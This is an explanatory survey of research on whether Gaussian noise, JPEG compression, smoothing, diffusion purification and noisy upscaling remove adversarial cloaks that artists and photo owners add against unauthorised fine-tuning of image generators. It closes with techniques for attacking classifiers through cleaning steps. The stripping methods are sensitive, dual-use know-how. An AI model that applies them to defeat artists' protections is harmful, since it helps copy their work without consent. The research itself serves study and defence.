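# Whether noise, JPEG compression, denoising and upscaling can undo adversarial cloaks on training images

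## What is a cloak on a training image, and what would count as undoing it?

A cloak is a small change, hard for people to see, that an image's owner adds to mislead any model trained on the image. Artists use cloaks against people who train image generators to copy their style, and other people put them on photographs of their own faces. The owner runs a program such as Glaze, from the University of Chicago, and posts only the altered picture. A mimic is someone who downloads the pictures and trains a model on them without permission. A mimic who suspects a cloak can process the pictures before training to try to weaken it. Papers call this purification, but cleaning is the plainer word. Whether cleaning works depends on how the cloak misleads the model and on what counts as success.

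### Small changes with large effects

Cloaks are based on a discovery about classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for tiny changes that would make a network mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly, and found one for every picture they tried. With changes that people could hardly see, they got one well-known network to label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

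A computed change to an image can cause far more errors than larger random noise. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes averaging 0.058 made one small network misclassify every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of digits.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a network. A network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the total, then with n values and weights of average magnitude m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so a very small ε can produce a large shift. Random noise increases some terms and decreases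 about as many others, so most of its effect cancels. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the reasoning to carry over, and a one-step attack built on it fooled a range of networks.

The owner has to limit how much the cloak changes the image, or the picture will look worse. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and there are two common ways to set it. One is to limit the change to each pixel. A budget of 8/255, for example, means that no colour value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other is to limit a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, where 0 means identical. The rest of the procedure is much the same everywhere. The program nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases (or decreases)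 some chosen quantity, trims the result back to the budget, and repeats, often about a hundred times. For image generators, the choice of quantity follows from how they train.

### Teaching a generator from a few pictures

The usual target is a latent diffusion model, the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and that Stable Diffusion made widely available. An encoder E turns a picture x into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = E(x), and a decoder turns latents back into pictures. A separate network, the denoiser, learns to predict the random noise added to a latent during training, given the noisy latent and the picture's caption. The training error is the squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes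 it step by step.

Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a handful of new pictures. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) needs only three to five photographs of, say, one dog. The user captions each of them "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare word with almost no prior meaning to the model, and continues the ordinary denoising training until the model associates that word with that dog. The model also trains on pictures of dogs that it generated before fine-tuning, so that it does not forget what other dogs look like.

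Copying an artist works the same way, with each caption given a phrase such as "by" followed by a special word. Many people use a lighter variant called LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Glaze* that copying an artist takes about 20 artworks and under 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) use a single artwork in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*

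### Two places to interfere

An encoder cloak goes after the latent. The owner picks a target latent t that belongs to some other picture and looks for the change δ that solves

minimise the distance between E(x + δ) and t, while the visible change stays at or below p,

where p is the perturbation budget. People still see the original. The denoiser, which never handles pixels, trains on something close to the target.

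To choose t, Shan and colleagues' program picks a style moderately far from the artist's own, has a style-transfer model repaint the artwork in that style, and uses the latent of the repainted version. Both versions show the same scene, so most of the allowed perturbation goes toward changing the style rather than moving objects. The Glaze project's website gives the example of a realist charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to a person but resembles a Jackson Pollock to the model. Someone who then prompts for the charcoal artist's style gets something else, often an incoherent blend.

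The tool Mist (Liang and Wu, 2023) also has an encoder mode, but its target is a fixed image rather than a style. The default target is a dense pattern made from the word "MIST". The choice of target considerably affects how far generated pictures drift from the originals, which Liang and Wu measured with FID, a score that is higher when the pictures are further apart. The FID was 274 for uncloaked Van Gogh paintings, 326 with a plain black target, 393 with the "MIST" pattern and 498 with a photograph of a building.

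A denoiser cloak has no target and instead raises the training error, on the theory that a model that cannot predict the noise on these pictures will not learn from them. Mist has a mode for this too, and its default setting combines it with the encoder mode. But the denoiser changes during fine-tuning, so a cloak computed against the original denoiser may work less well against the changed one. Liang and Wu's results fit this explanation. The denoiser mode did best against textual inversion, which learns only a new word and leaves the model fixed, while the encoder mode did better against DreamBooth.

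Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, dealt with the moving target by simulating the mimic. Their program fine-tunes a stand-in model for a little while, adjusts the cloak to raise that model's error, trains the stand-in on the newly cloaked photographs, and goes round again. They tested it on faces, with four photographs per person, and counted how often a face detector found no face in the pictures that the fine-tuned model produced. The count depends heavily on the budget:

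| Per-pixel budget | Visible change (LPIPS) | Generated pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| no cloak | – | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 44% |
| 0.05 (default) | 0.21 | 63% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 80% |

A nearly invisible cloak had no effect by this count. In a separate study at the default budget, 40 people looked at six pictures from each model. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality when the model had trained on ordinary photographs, and 0.42 when it had trained on cloaked ones.

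The two kinds of cloak are less distinct than their names suggest. A 2024 survey by Peng, Yang and colleagues, *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, reports a finding that the encoder is the weak point even when a cloak is meant to target the denoiser. Attacks on the denoiser alone, made directly on the latents, had little effect even with a larger budget. Small experiments in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also suggest that the encoder is the weak point. If that is right, both kinds of cloak depend on a fine pixel pattern getting through the encoder, and a cleaning step that disturbs the pattern could weaken both.

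### Cloaks that spoil a label

Some cloaks are meant to make a model mislabel images and have nothing to do with generated pictures. Fawkes and LowKey protect face photographs against face recognition. Fawkes alters a photograph so that a recogniser places it near a different person, and a system trained on such photographs should then fail to identify the real face. Unlearnable examples apply a similar idea to classifiers in general. They are training images altered so that a classifier trained on them performs badly on normal images.

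That difference in aim makes generators harder to cloak against than face recognisers. Shan and colleagues point out that a face recogniser keeps mostly the information that tells people apart, whereas a generator has to rebuild the whole picture and so also keeps objects, layout and colour. Shifting a generator's representation by the same distance therefore takes a larger perturbation. When they tried Fawkes and LowKey against style mimicry, both did poorly, even with visible cloaks. The difference also affects how to tell whether cleaning has worked. Accuracy on normal images largely answers this for a classifier, but there is no equivalent number for how well a painting style has been copied.

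### The owner moves first

The owner always acts first, computing the cloak, publishing the altered picture and keeping the original private. The mimic later collects the published pictures, decides how to process them, chooses a base model and a training script, and trains. The owner cannot revise a picture that someone has already downloaded, but the mimic can try one method after another or wait for better tools. Some researchers therefore think the mimic must win in the end. The Glaze project itself warns that a future algorithm may expose art that its tool protects today.

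So the owner has to guess which base model and captions the mimic will use. Van Le and colleagues call the setting "convenient" when the owner knows both and "adverse" when some of that is unknown. They also tested what happens when the mimic has some uncloaked photographs. With all four training photographs cloaked, 63% of the generated pictures had no detectable face. The figure was 29% with two cloaked and 8% with one, about the same as with no cloak. A mimic who can find enough uncloaked pictures therefore has little need to clean the cloaked ones. For this reason, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, assume that every picture the artist has online is cloaked, which is the hard case for the mimic and the one where cleaning matters.

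### What "undo" can mean

In the most literal sense, undoing a cloak means restoring the original pixels. Hardly any cleaning method does this, and a mimic has little reason to want it. Hönig and colleagues note that adding noise leaves the cloak in place and puts noise on top of it. An upscaler predicts new pixels, so its output may look like the original without matching it. The protection can also weaken without any change to the pixels. When Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned on uncleaned Glaze-cloaked art, using a common script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used, they got much better imitations.

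Researchers who test cleaning therefore mostly look at the trained model or its output. One standard is that the model behaves as if nobody had cloaked the images. Hönig and colleagues test this by showing people a picture from a model trained on cloaked art and one from a model trained on the same artist's uncloaked art, then asking which is better. If people choose the cloaked-art model's picture half the time, the cloak has made no difference that they can see. Kang and colleagues automate this comparison with a score that is 0 when a model trained on the cloaked art imitates the artist as well as one trained on the originals, and 1 when it does no better than the base model without that training.

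The other standard is whether the output is good enough for the mimic's purpose. Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare imitations with the real work and rate how well the protection had worked. Kang and colleagues had five raters mark the score at which about half, or about 80%, of the generated pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use. Even at the 80% mark, a mimic who generates fifty pictures could still use about ten, which may be enough.

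A cloak can count as undone by either standard but not the other. Imitations made from cleaned art may look worse than those made from uncloaked art and still be good enough to sell. A weak generator may also produce poor imitations without any cloak. When artists judged imitations of living painters by an older model, DALL·E-mega, about 32% of the artists rated the protection successful although the training pictures were not cloaked. Hönig and colleagues chose side-by-side comparison partly for this reason. Their raters were paid members of the public, not artists, mainly because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part. They defend the choice by arguing that ordinary people are the ones who might buy the copy.

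## What do noise, JPEG, denoising and upscaling do to a small perturbation?

A mimic who has only the published picture cannot work out the cloak exactly and subtract it, so every method changes the whole picture. The mimic hopes this will weaken the cloak more than it harms the art.

### Adding noise

The simplest such change is Gaussian noise. A program adds a random number to each colour value in the picture. These numbers are usually small and are negative as often as positive, and their standard deviation σ gives their typical size. The cloak is still present under the noise, so anyone who kept the random numbers could subtract them and get the cloaked picture back.

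Noise can leave a cloak far from gone even when it is typically larger than the cloak at any single pixel. Suppose a cloak moves each of the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour image up or down by the full 8/255. The cloak's overall size, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 8/255 × √786,432, or about 27.8. If the added noise has σ = 0.1, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, a typical random change to one value is about 25 levels out of 255, compared with 8 for the cloak. But the ratio ‖δ‖/σ, which takes in the cloak's changes across the whole image, is about 278.

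That ratio matters because a known pattern can be picked out by a sum in which the noise mostly cancels. Someone who has both the original and the cloak can subtract the original from the noisy picture, multiply each remaining value by the cloak's value at the same place, add up the products and divide by ‖δ‖. The cloak contributes 27.8 to the result and the noise contributes a random number of typical size 0.1, so the cloak is unmistakable.

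*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can find a watermark, a hidden mark that an owner can later detect, after noise is added. No detector can do better than a person who receives one random number and must guess which of two bell curves it came from. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. One is centred at 0 and the other at L‖δ‖/σ, where L measures how far the mark moves the representation that receives the noise. For noise added straight to the pixels, L is 1. In the paper's worked case, σ is 1.16 times ‖δ‖, so the centres are only 0.86 apart, and a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of unmarked pictures must miss at least 78% of marked ones. Hiding the cloak above equally well would take a σ of about 32, which would obliterate the picture, since its pixel values lie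 between 0 and 1.

A guarantee for classifiers asks for less noise, though still far too much. *Randomised smoothing* is a method that labels a picture by taking the most common answer over many noisy copies. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) applies its bound to diffusion noise: the answer cannot change if

σ > 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is the probability of the leading label under noise, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Even with p₁ at 99.9% and p₂ at 0.1%, the cloak above needs σ of about 9, or 90 times the noise in the example.

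These worst-case results cover any change of that size, even one that turns the picture into a different picture, so they don't show that ordinary noise is useless against cloaks. A network is also much worse at detecting a cloak than someone who has both the original image and the cloak, so the practical question is whether the network still responds to the cloak after noise is added.

There is some reason to expect that a network often responds less to a cloak once noise is added. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) computed a change to each of 1,000 small photographs that misled a classifier. They then started from random changes of the same size and gradually turned them towards the computed one. Accuracy fell abruptly once the change was close enough to the computed direction, so a classifier seems to be sensitive to a narrow range of directions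 around each picture. Noise gives the network a different picture to process, and a cloak computed for the noise-free version may no longer lie within that range. This plausibly explains why noise helps a mimic, but it doesn't show that noise will weaken any particular cloak.

The effect of noise on a cloak can be measured more directly in image generators, because their training already adds noise to the latents, at strengths from almost none to almost total. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured the training error of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 21 noise strengths, on 1,000 ordinary pictures and again after adding a denoiser cloak to them. The cloak raised the error at low and middle strengths but made no difference at high strengths. Noise hiding the cloak does not fully explain the result at high strengths. When a latent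 is nearly pure noise, the model can predict the noise well by returning its input, so it also learns little about the art.

### JPEG compression

JPEG, unlike noise, permanently discards information. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), a study of JPEG as a defence for classifiers, describes the steps. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution, because people notice colour detail less. This can largely average out a cloak whose colour shifts alternate from one pixel to the next. The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each giving the amount of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Finally, it divides each coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole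 number. A viewer multiplies the stored numbers by the step size to rebuild the picture.

JPEG's rounding steps are larger for fine patterns, which people see less well, and at lower quality settings. Das and colleagues argue that this is why JPEG weakens adversarial changes in particular. The programs that compute these changes don't match them to the frequencies of a natural picture, so they tend to add a lot of fine detail.

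The step sizes below come from the example brightness table in the JPEG standard, which much common software uses. Suppose one coefficient in a block is zero in the original picture and a cloak adds 32 to it, which changes pixels in the block by at most about 8 levels.

| Pattern | Quality | Step | 32 ÷ step | Coefficient after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 50 | 99 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Coarse | 50 | 12 | 2.67 | 36 |
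| Finest | 75 | 50 | 0.64 | 50 |
| Coarse | 75 | 6 | 5.33 | 30 |

At quality 50 the fine pattern disappears and the coarse one becomes slightly stronger. At quality 75 rounding up strengthens the fine pattern from 32 to 50, and the largest pixel change grows from about 8 levels to about 12, which exceeds the owner's budget.

But 32 is a large coefficient for a cloak with a budget of 8 levels. If every pixel in a brightness block moves by 8, the squared changes add up to 64 × 64 = 4,096, and the DCT preserves that total. Spread evenly over the 64 patterns, it gives each a coefficient of 8. A coefficient of 8 rounds to zero at either quality in the finest pattern but survives at both in the coarse pattern. An owner who wanted a cloak to survive JPEG would therefore put it into coarse patterns, where it is also easier to see. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling,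 Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) recommends research on low-frequency protection of this kind.

Real pictures also have their own coefficients, which complicates the table. At quality 50, a coefficient of 30 in the finest pattern rounds to 0. If the cloak adds 32, the total of 62 rounds to a full step of 99, so an addition of 32 has made a difference of 99. In a clear sky, the picture's fine coefficients are close to zero, and JPEG deletes most small additions. In a busy texture, the sums fall on either side of the rounding points, so the cloak's carefully chosen values turn into errors of zero in some places and a whole step in others. The pixels there may end up no closer to the original, but JPEG has destroyed the arrangement that made the cloak effective.

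### What JPEG does before textual inversion

Styborski and colleagues looked for this effect in cloaks against image generators. Their mimic uses textual inversion, which learns only a new word. They photographed ten objects five times each and also used CustomConcept101, a public collection for this kind of training. They cloaked the pictures in six ways, with a budget of 16/256, twice that in the examples above. Four cloaks push the denoiser's training error up or down, one is an encoder cloak, and one disrupts the process that generates or edits pictures.

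Before compression, a histogram of the pixel changes had two peaks, near the upper and lower limits of the budget. This is expected, because each pixel can add a little to the effect and the budget limits only the largest change, so the program pushes most pixels close to the limit. After JPEG, the histogram had a single peak near zero and looked roughly Gaussian. Styborski and colleagues interpret this as random compression errors replacing the optimised signal.

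They also compared the latents' power spectra, which measure the amount of variation at each scale, from coarse to fine. One denoiser cloak gave latents more high-frequency (fine-scale) power than those of ordinary pictures, while the encoder cloak and another denoiser cloak gave them less. JPEG moved all of the spectra towards those of ordinary pictures' latents.

The histogram is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the compressed, cloaked pictures with the uncompressed originals, which mixes what is left of the cloak with the error that JPEG adds to any picture. If those errors are widely spread, they can merge a two-peaked pattern into a single hump even if much of the pattern remains. The latent spectra are better evidence because the denoiser trains on latents, but a spectrum measures only how much variation there is at each scale, not how that variation is arranged.

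So the training results matter more. For each object, Styborski and colleagues trained the new word, generated 120 pictures and compared them with the uncloaked photographs. They used three automatic scores. One is similarity according to DINOv2, an image-recognition network, where higher means more alike. Another is FID, where lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and higher is better. These are the averages on CustomConcept101:

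| Treatment | Similarity, uncloaked | Similarity, cloaked | FID, cloaked | CLIP score, cloaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 365 | 0.48 |
| JPEG | 0.45 | 0.37 | 286 | 0.50 |
| AdverseCleaner (smoothing tool) | 0.45 | 0.26 | 342 | 0.49 |
| Regen (diffusion, on latents) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 374 | 0.48 |
| PDMPure (diffusion, on pixels) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 361 | 0.50 |
| JPEG plus two training changes | 0.48 | 0.46 | 252 | 0.53 |

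Training on untreated, uncloaked pictures gave an FID of 251 and a CLIP score of 0.53. JPEG therefore recovered nearly two thirds of the similarity that the cloaks had removed, with almost no harm to uncloaked pictures. It recovered less than half on the ten objects, raising similarity from 0.18 to 0.29, against 0.44 for uncloaked photographs. The gain also varied with the cloak. For the encoder cloak on CustomConcept101, similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.33.

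Styborski and colleagues conclude that JPEG alone does not let textual inversion learn from cloaked pictures, so they use it as the first of three steps. The second is to train only at the higher noise strengths, where they had found the cloaks to have less influence. The third is to ignore the training error outside the object, because they had found that the new word was also learning the background of cloaked pictures. Training on ordinary photographs reduced the error mainly on the object, but training on cloaked ones reduced it by the same proportion everywhere. Together, the three steps brought the cloaked average to 0.46, the same as ordinary training on uncloaked pictures.

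Training only at higher noise strengths, without JPEG, raised similarity from 0.10 to 0.25 for one denoiser cloak but only from 0.10 to 0.12 for the encoder cloak. An encoder cloak shifts the latent before training noise is added, and the shift is probably large enough to persist through the noise. When JPEG was applied first, similarity for the encoder cloak reached 0.44 with the same training change.

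These are photographs of objects and automatic scores. They say little directly about whether a painter's style comes through.

### Smoothing filters and trained denoisers

A smoothing filter computes each new pixel from its neighbours by a fixed rule, the simplest being to average them. If a cloak has moved every pixel in a flat area at level 100 to either 92 or 108, more or less at random, the average of nine neighbours will typically land within about 3 levels of 100, so most of the cloak is gone. Averaging also turns sharp edges between dark and light into gradual ramps, so it blurs an artist's line work.

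Das and colleagues compared JPEG with two filters. One, the median filter, takes the middle value of the window instead and keeps edges sharper. It doesn't work well on a two-peaked cloak, because if all nine values are 92 or 108, the middle one is too. The filter moves each pixel to whichever value is more common around it, which turns a fine pattern into a blotchier one of the same height. A larger window removes more, but in their tests seven-pixel windows led to extremely poor accuracy. The other filter, total variation denoising, finds a picture close to the input in which neighbouring pixels differ less overall. It also blurs when applied strongly.

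A trained denoiser uses a neural network instead of a fixed rule. Its developers add noise to clean pictures and train the network to recover the originals. It can keep edges that an averaging filter would smear, because it has learned what edges look like. What it removes depends on its training data. A cloak is weaker and more structured than the random noise in a typical training set, so the network may not treat it as noise.

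Zhao and colleagues describe the same difficulty with removing watermarks. Destructive methods, such as JPEG and added noise, remove the mark but noticeably damage the picture. Constructive methods, such as blurring and trained denoisers, treat the mark as noise and try to remove it, but struggle with marks designed to be resilient. The paper proposes first damaging the picture with noise and then rebuilding it, because the second step can detect the added noise.

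### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models suit the rebuilding step well, since removing noise is the task they train on. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method, which they called DiffPure, to protect classifiers. It has two steps. The first mixes the altered picture x with random noise ε:

noisy picture = √α × x + √(1 − α) × ε,

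where α is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. The second runs the diffusion model's usual generating process, but starts from this noisy picture and not from pure noise. At each stage the model predicts the noise and removes some of it, and in most versions the process also adds a little fresh noise. The large shapes in the picture are still visible through the starting noise, so the model keeps them. The noise has covered the fine detail, and the model supplies new detail of a kind that was common in its training pictures. A filter can only recombine pixels that are already there.

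Nie and colleagues proved two things about the choice of noise. Consider all ordinary pictures as one distribution and all altered pictures as another. As noise increases, the two distributions move steadily closer, by a standard measure called KL divergence. With enough noise the model starts from nearly the same place whether or not there was a cloak. Their second theorem gives a limit on how far the cleaned picture can be from the original:

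distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + σ × C + γ × S.

Here σ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture, γ also grows with the noise, S limits the size of the model's corrections, and C depends mainly on the number of values in the picture. More noise weakens the cloak but raises this limit, so the best setting is somewhere in between. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, C is at least 1,254, so even σ = 0.1 allows a drift of 125 from the second term alone, more than four times the size of the example cloak. The formula is only an upper limit, but it gives no reason to think that the cleaned picture will be closer to the original than the cloaked one was.

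Liu and Wei found that purification moves an altered picture further from the original, contrary to the common view that it restores the original. On small photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average distance from the original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. A measure of visible structure, on which 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The result held for several kinds of attack, for a second set of photographs and for random changes.

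They then measured how the model changes the differences between many slightly altered copies of one photograph, spread around it at a distance of about 1.0. The outputs were 3.28 from their centre when each copy went through the model with its own random noise, but only 0.24 when all copies had the same noise. The random noise therefore largely determines which nearby picture comes out, while small differences in the input shrink to about a quarter of their size. More noise shrank them further. In one common version of the process, 55% of a small random change remained at the lowest noise level tested and 20% at the highest.

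This suits a mimic, who doesn't need the original pixels. But according to Liu and Wei's analysis, the model shrinks changes that would make a picture look less natural and largely preserves changes from one natural-looking picture to another. A cloak that resembled ordinary picture content would therefore be more likely to survive.

The usual response when part of a cloak survives cleaning is to add more noise, but this also alters the picture's own content. Pleimling and colleagues, who clean images with general image-editing models, note that higher settings destroy protection more effectively but may also alter a person's facial identity. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with watermarks. Reconstruction removed more than 99% of three kinds of watermark that changed colour values by roughly 2 to 3 levels out of 255. A fourth kind, StegaStamp, changed them by nearly 10 levels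 and was removed only with heavy noise. A cloak that uses a full budget of 8 levels is much closer in size to StegaStamp than to the other three.

The effect also depends on where the noise is added. Some purifiers add it directly to the pixels. Others, including the diffusion version that Zhao and colleagues tested, first pass the picture through an encoder and add noise to the latent. With a neural encoder, L, the bound on how far the latent moves relative to the pixels, has no known general value and must be estimated for each picture. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, L was at most 1 for 500 watermarked photographs, meaning that the watermark moved each picture's latent no further than it moved the pixels. An encoder cloak is designed to move the latent a long way with a small change in pixels. If the purifier uses the same encoder, the cloak has already moved the latent by the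 time noise is added.

This may explain the odd results for diffusion methods in the table above. Regen is the reconstruction method of Zhao and colleagues, and Styborski and colleagues ran it with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same model that they then trained. It left the score for uncloaked pictures at 0.46 and did not undo the encoder cloak, for which the score stayed at about 0.1. PDMPure, which works on pixels, gave almost the same score whatever the cloak, but it also cut the score for uncloaked pictures from 0.46 to 0.25, apparently because it removed much of the object along with the cloak. Adding JPEG before Regen improved its results, as expected if the problem starts at the encoder, while adding JPEG before PDMPure made its results worse.

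Hönig and colleagues avoided the first problem in their version by purifying with a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL, and fine-tuning a different one. They also gave the purifier a caption of each picture, which helps it add detail that fits the subject.

### Upscaling and Noisy Upscaling

Hönig and colleagues found that upscaling a cloaked artwork directly roughly preserved the cloak, although earlier research had found that upscaling weakens adversarial changes aimed at classifiers. Upscalers are appealing for cleaning because much of their output consists of newly predicted pixels. But they predict those pixels from the fine detail in the small picture, and they cannot distinguish a cloak from brush marks. An upscaler designed for clean input will render both at the higher resolution.

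Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by compressing cloaked images with JPEG to weaken the cloak, then upscaling them to repair the damage. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler made the JPEG damage worse by magnifying compression marks such as the edges of the 8 by 8 blocks. It could also magnify a strong cloak, although they report only that the cloak survived.

Noisy Upscaling replaces JPEG compression with Gaussian noise. The Stable Diffusion Upscaler was trained on pictures with added noise, and it takes the noise level as a second input. A user can add noise at a known level and pass that level to the upscaler, which has learned to ignore detail of about that size and predict the picture without it.

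The cloak disappears along with the noise because the two are hard to tell apart pixel by pixel. With σ = 0.1, the noise is typically 25.5 levels, and adding a cloak of 8 levels raises the total to only 26.7, about 5% more. The earlier ratio of 278 still holds, and someone with the original could still find the cloak in the noisy picture. But an upscaler does not have the original, and it trained on random noise, not on this cloak.

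Removing the cloak takes both steps, since noise alone leaves it in the image and upscaling alone carries it over. Hönig and colleagues could see neither noise nor cloak after both steps, and models trained on the resulting images reached a median success rate above 40%, where 50% would mean no difference from training on uncloaked images. As with diffusion purification, this result has no mathematical guarantee, because the cloak is far too large for the theorems to apply at any noise level that leaves a usable picture. A cloak computed with the upscaler in mind might therefore survive.

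## What did the study of adversarial examples find about cleaning images?

Attempts to clean adversarial images began several years before art cloaks, in a different setting. An attacker alters a picture to make an already trained classifier mislabel it, and the classifier's owner cleans every incoming picture, hoping to restore the right label. Success is easy to measure as the share of altered pictures that the classifier labels correctly after cleaning.

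### JPEG as a defence, 2016 to 2018

Most classifiers learn from JPEG images. An adversarial change will probably push an image out of the set that JPEG can produce, so compressing it again might push it back. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested this in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, using ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They altered each validation photograph with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, compressed the result and gave it to a network that labelled 58% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

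| Change to each colour value (out of 255) | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation size, but only about 16% at the largest. As a control at the smallest size, Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the changes that JPEG had made to each picture into random positions, then added the shuffled changes instead of using JPEG. Accuracy fell to 7%, lower than with no treatment, so JPEG had not helped merely by disturbing the picture.

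Compression leaves marks that can also confuse a classifier, so Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, retrained nine copies of a network, each on pictures compressed to a different quality. Each copy then voted on nine compressed versions of the incoming picture, for 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the one-step attack cut accuracy from 83% to 29%, and the vote restored it to 80%. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, cut accuracy to 27%, and the vote restored it to 83%. But the attacks in this comparison targeted the original network, not the nine copies that voted.

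In 2018, the same group's SHIELD compressed each 8 by 8 block at a randomly chosen quality and used four retrained networks. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it raised accuracy from about 10% to 72% against DeepFool and another attack that searches for minimal changes. Two other attacks, with a fixed limit of 4 levels per colour value, made changes more than twenty times as large overall. Against these, SHIELD reached 66% and 59%, and when the limit was 8 levels, its accuracy against the one-step attack fell to 49%. A cloak typically changes an image as much as its limit allows, so the lower figures are the better guide to cloaks. Das and colleagues again assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence.

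Compressing harder helps only up to a point. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) used a repeated attack, limited to changes of 15 levels, that reduced a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 photographs to 1.6%. Light JPEG compression raised accuracy to 3%, much heavier compression to 45%, and the heaviest their software allowed to only 23%. JPEG2000, a newer format that does not cut the picture into blocks, raised it to 51% at its smallest file size.

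### Random and hard to differentiate

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG with four other treatments on ImageNet:

- reducing each colour to a few possible values;
- averaging the classifier's answers over 30 random crops of the picture;
- dropping random pixels and rebuilding the smoothest picture that fits the rest, which they called total variance minimisation;
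- quilting, which rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches cut from unaltered photographs.

The study's classifier got 76% of ordinary photographs right and almost none of the attacked ones. Cropping the attacked images brought accuracy back to between 40% and 60%, and pixel dropping and quilting brought it back to between 30% and 40%. Retraining the network on treated images helped a great deal when the attacker had only the original network. When the attacker had the retrained network but did not know about the treatment, JPEG compression and colour reduction did poorly. Cropping, pixel dropping and quilting kept accuracy at 33% to 44% against a repeated attack, compared with 5% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples.

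Guo and colleagues offered an explanation based on gradients, which measure how a slight change to each pixel would change the classifier's error. An attack program needs gradients, so Guo and colleagues argued that even an attacker who knows about the cleaning step will struggle if that step is random and has no usable gradient. They considered randomness especially important because the attacker then has to fool the classifier on every version of the picture that the cleaning might produce.

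### How to attack through a cleaning step

JPEG's rounding can make gradients vanish. With a rounding step of 99, every coefficient from −49 to 49 becomes zero. Changing a coefficient from 8 to 9 therefore doesn't affect the output, so the computed gradient is zero. The attack program can't use it to work out how to change the image, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this effect in seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Their way round it rests on the fact that a good cleaning step g returns nearly the picture it received, so that g(x) ≈ x. A function that returns its input has a slope of 1, and they used that slope in place of the missing one:

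1. Clean the current altered picture x with the real cleaning step, which gives g(x).
2. Run the classifier on g(x) and measure how far its answer is from the label the attacker wants.
3. Work backwards through the classifier to find how each pixel of g(x) affects that error.
4. Apply those directions to x itself, as if the cleaning had changed nothing.
5. Trim x to the perturbation budget and return to step 1.

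In symbols, the program replaces the gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at g(x), where f is the classifier. Each update goes slightly the wrong way, but over many updates the errors matter little. Step 1 still has to use the real cleaning. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack failed or became many times weaker.

Random cleaning needs a second technique, *expectation over transformation*. Instead of fooling the classifier on one version of the picture, the program looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

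the average, over random transformations t, of log P(target label | t(x + δ)),

while keeping the visible change small. It cannot compute the average exactly, so at each step it draws some random transformations, finds the gradient for each and moves in the average direction. Against one of the nine defences, ten draws per step were enough.

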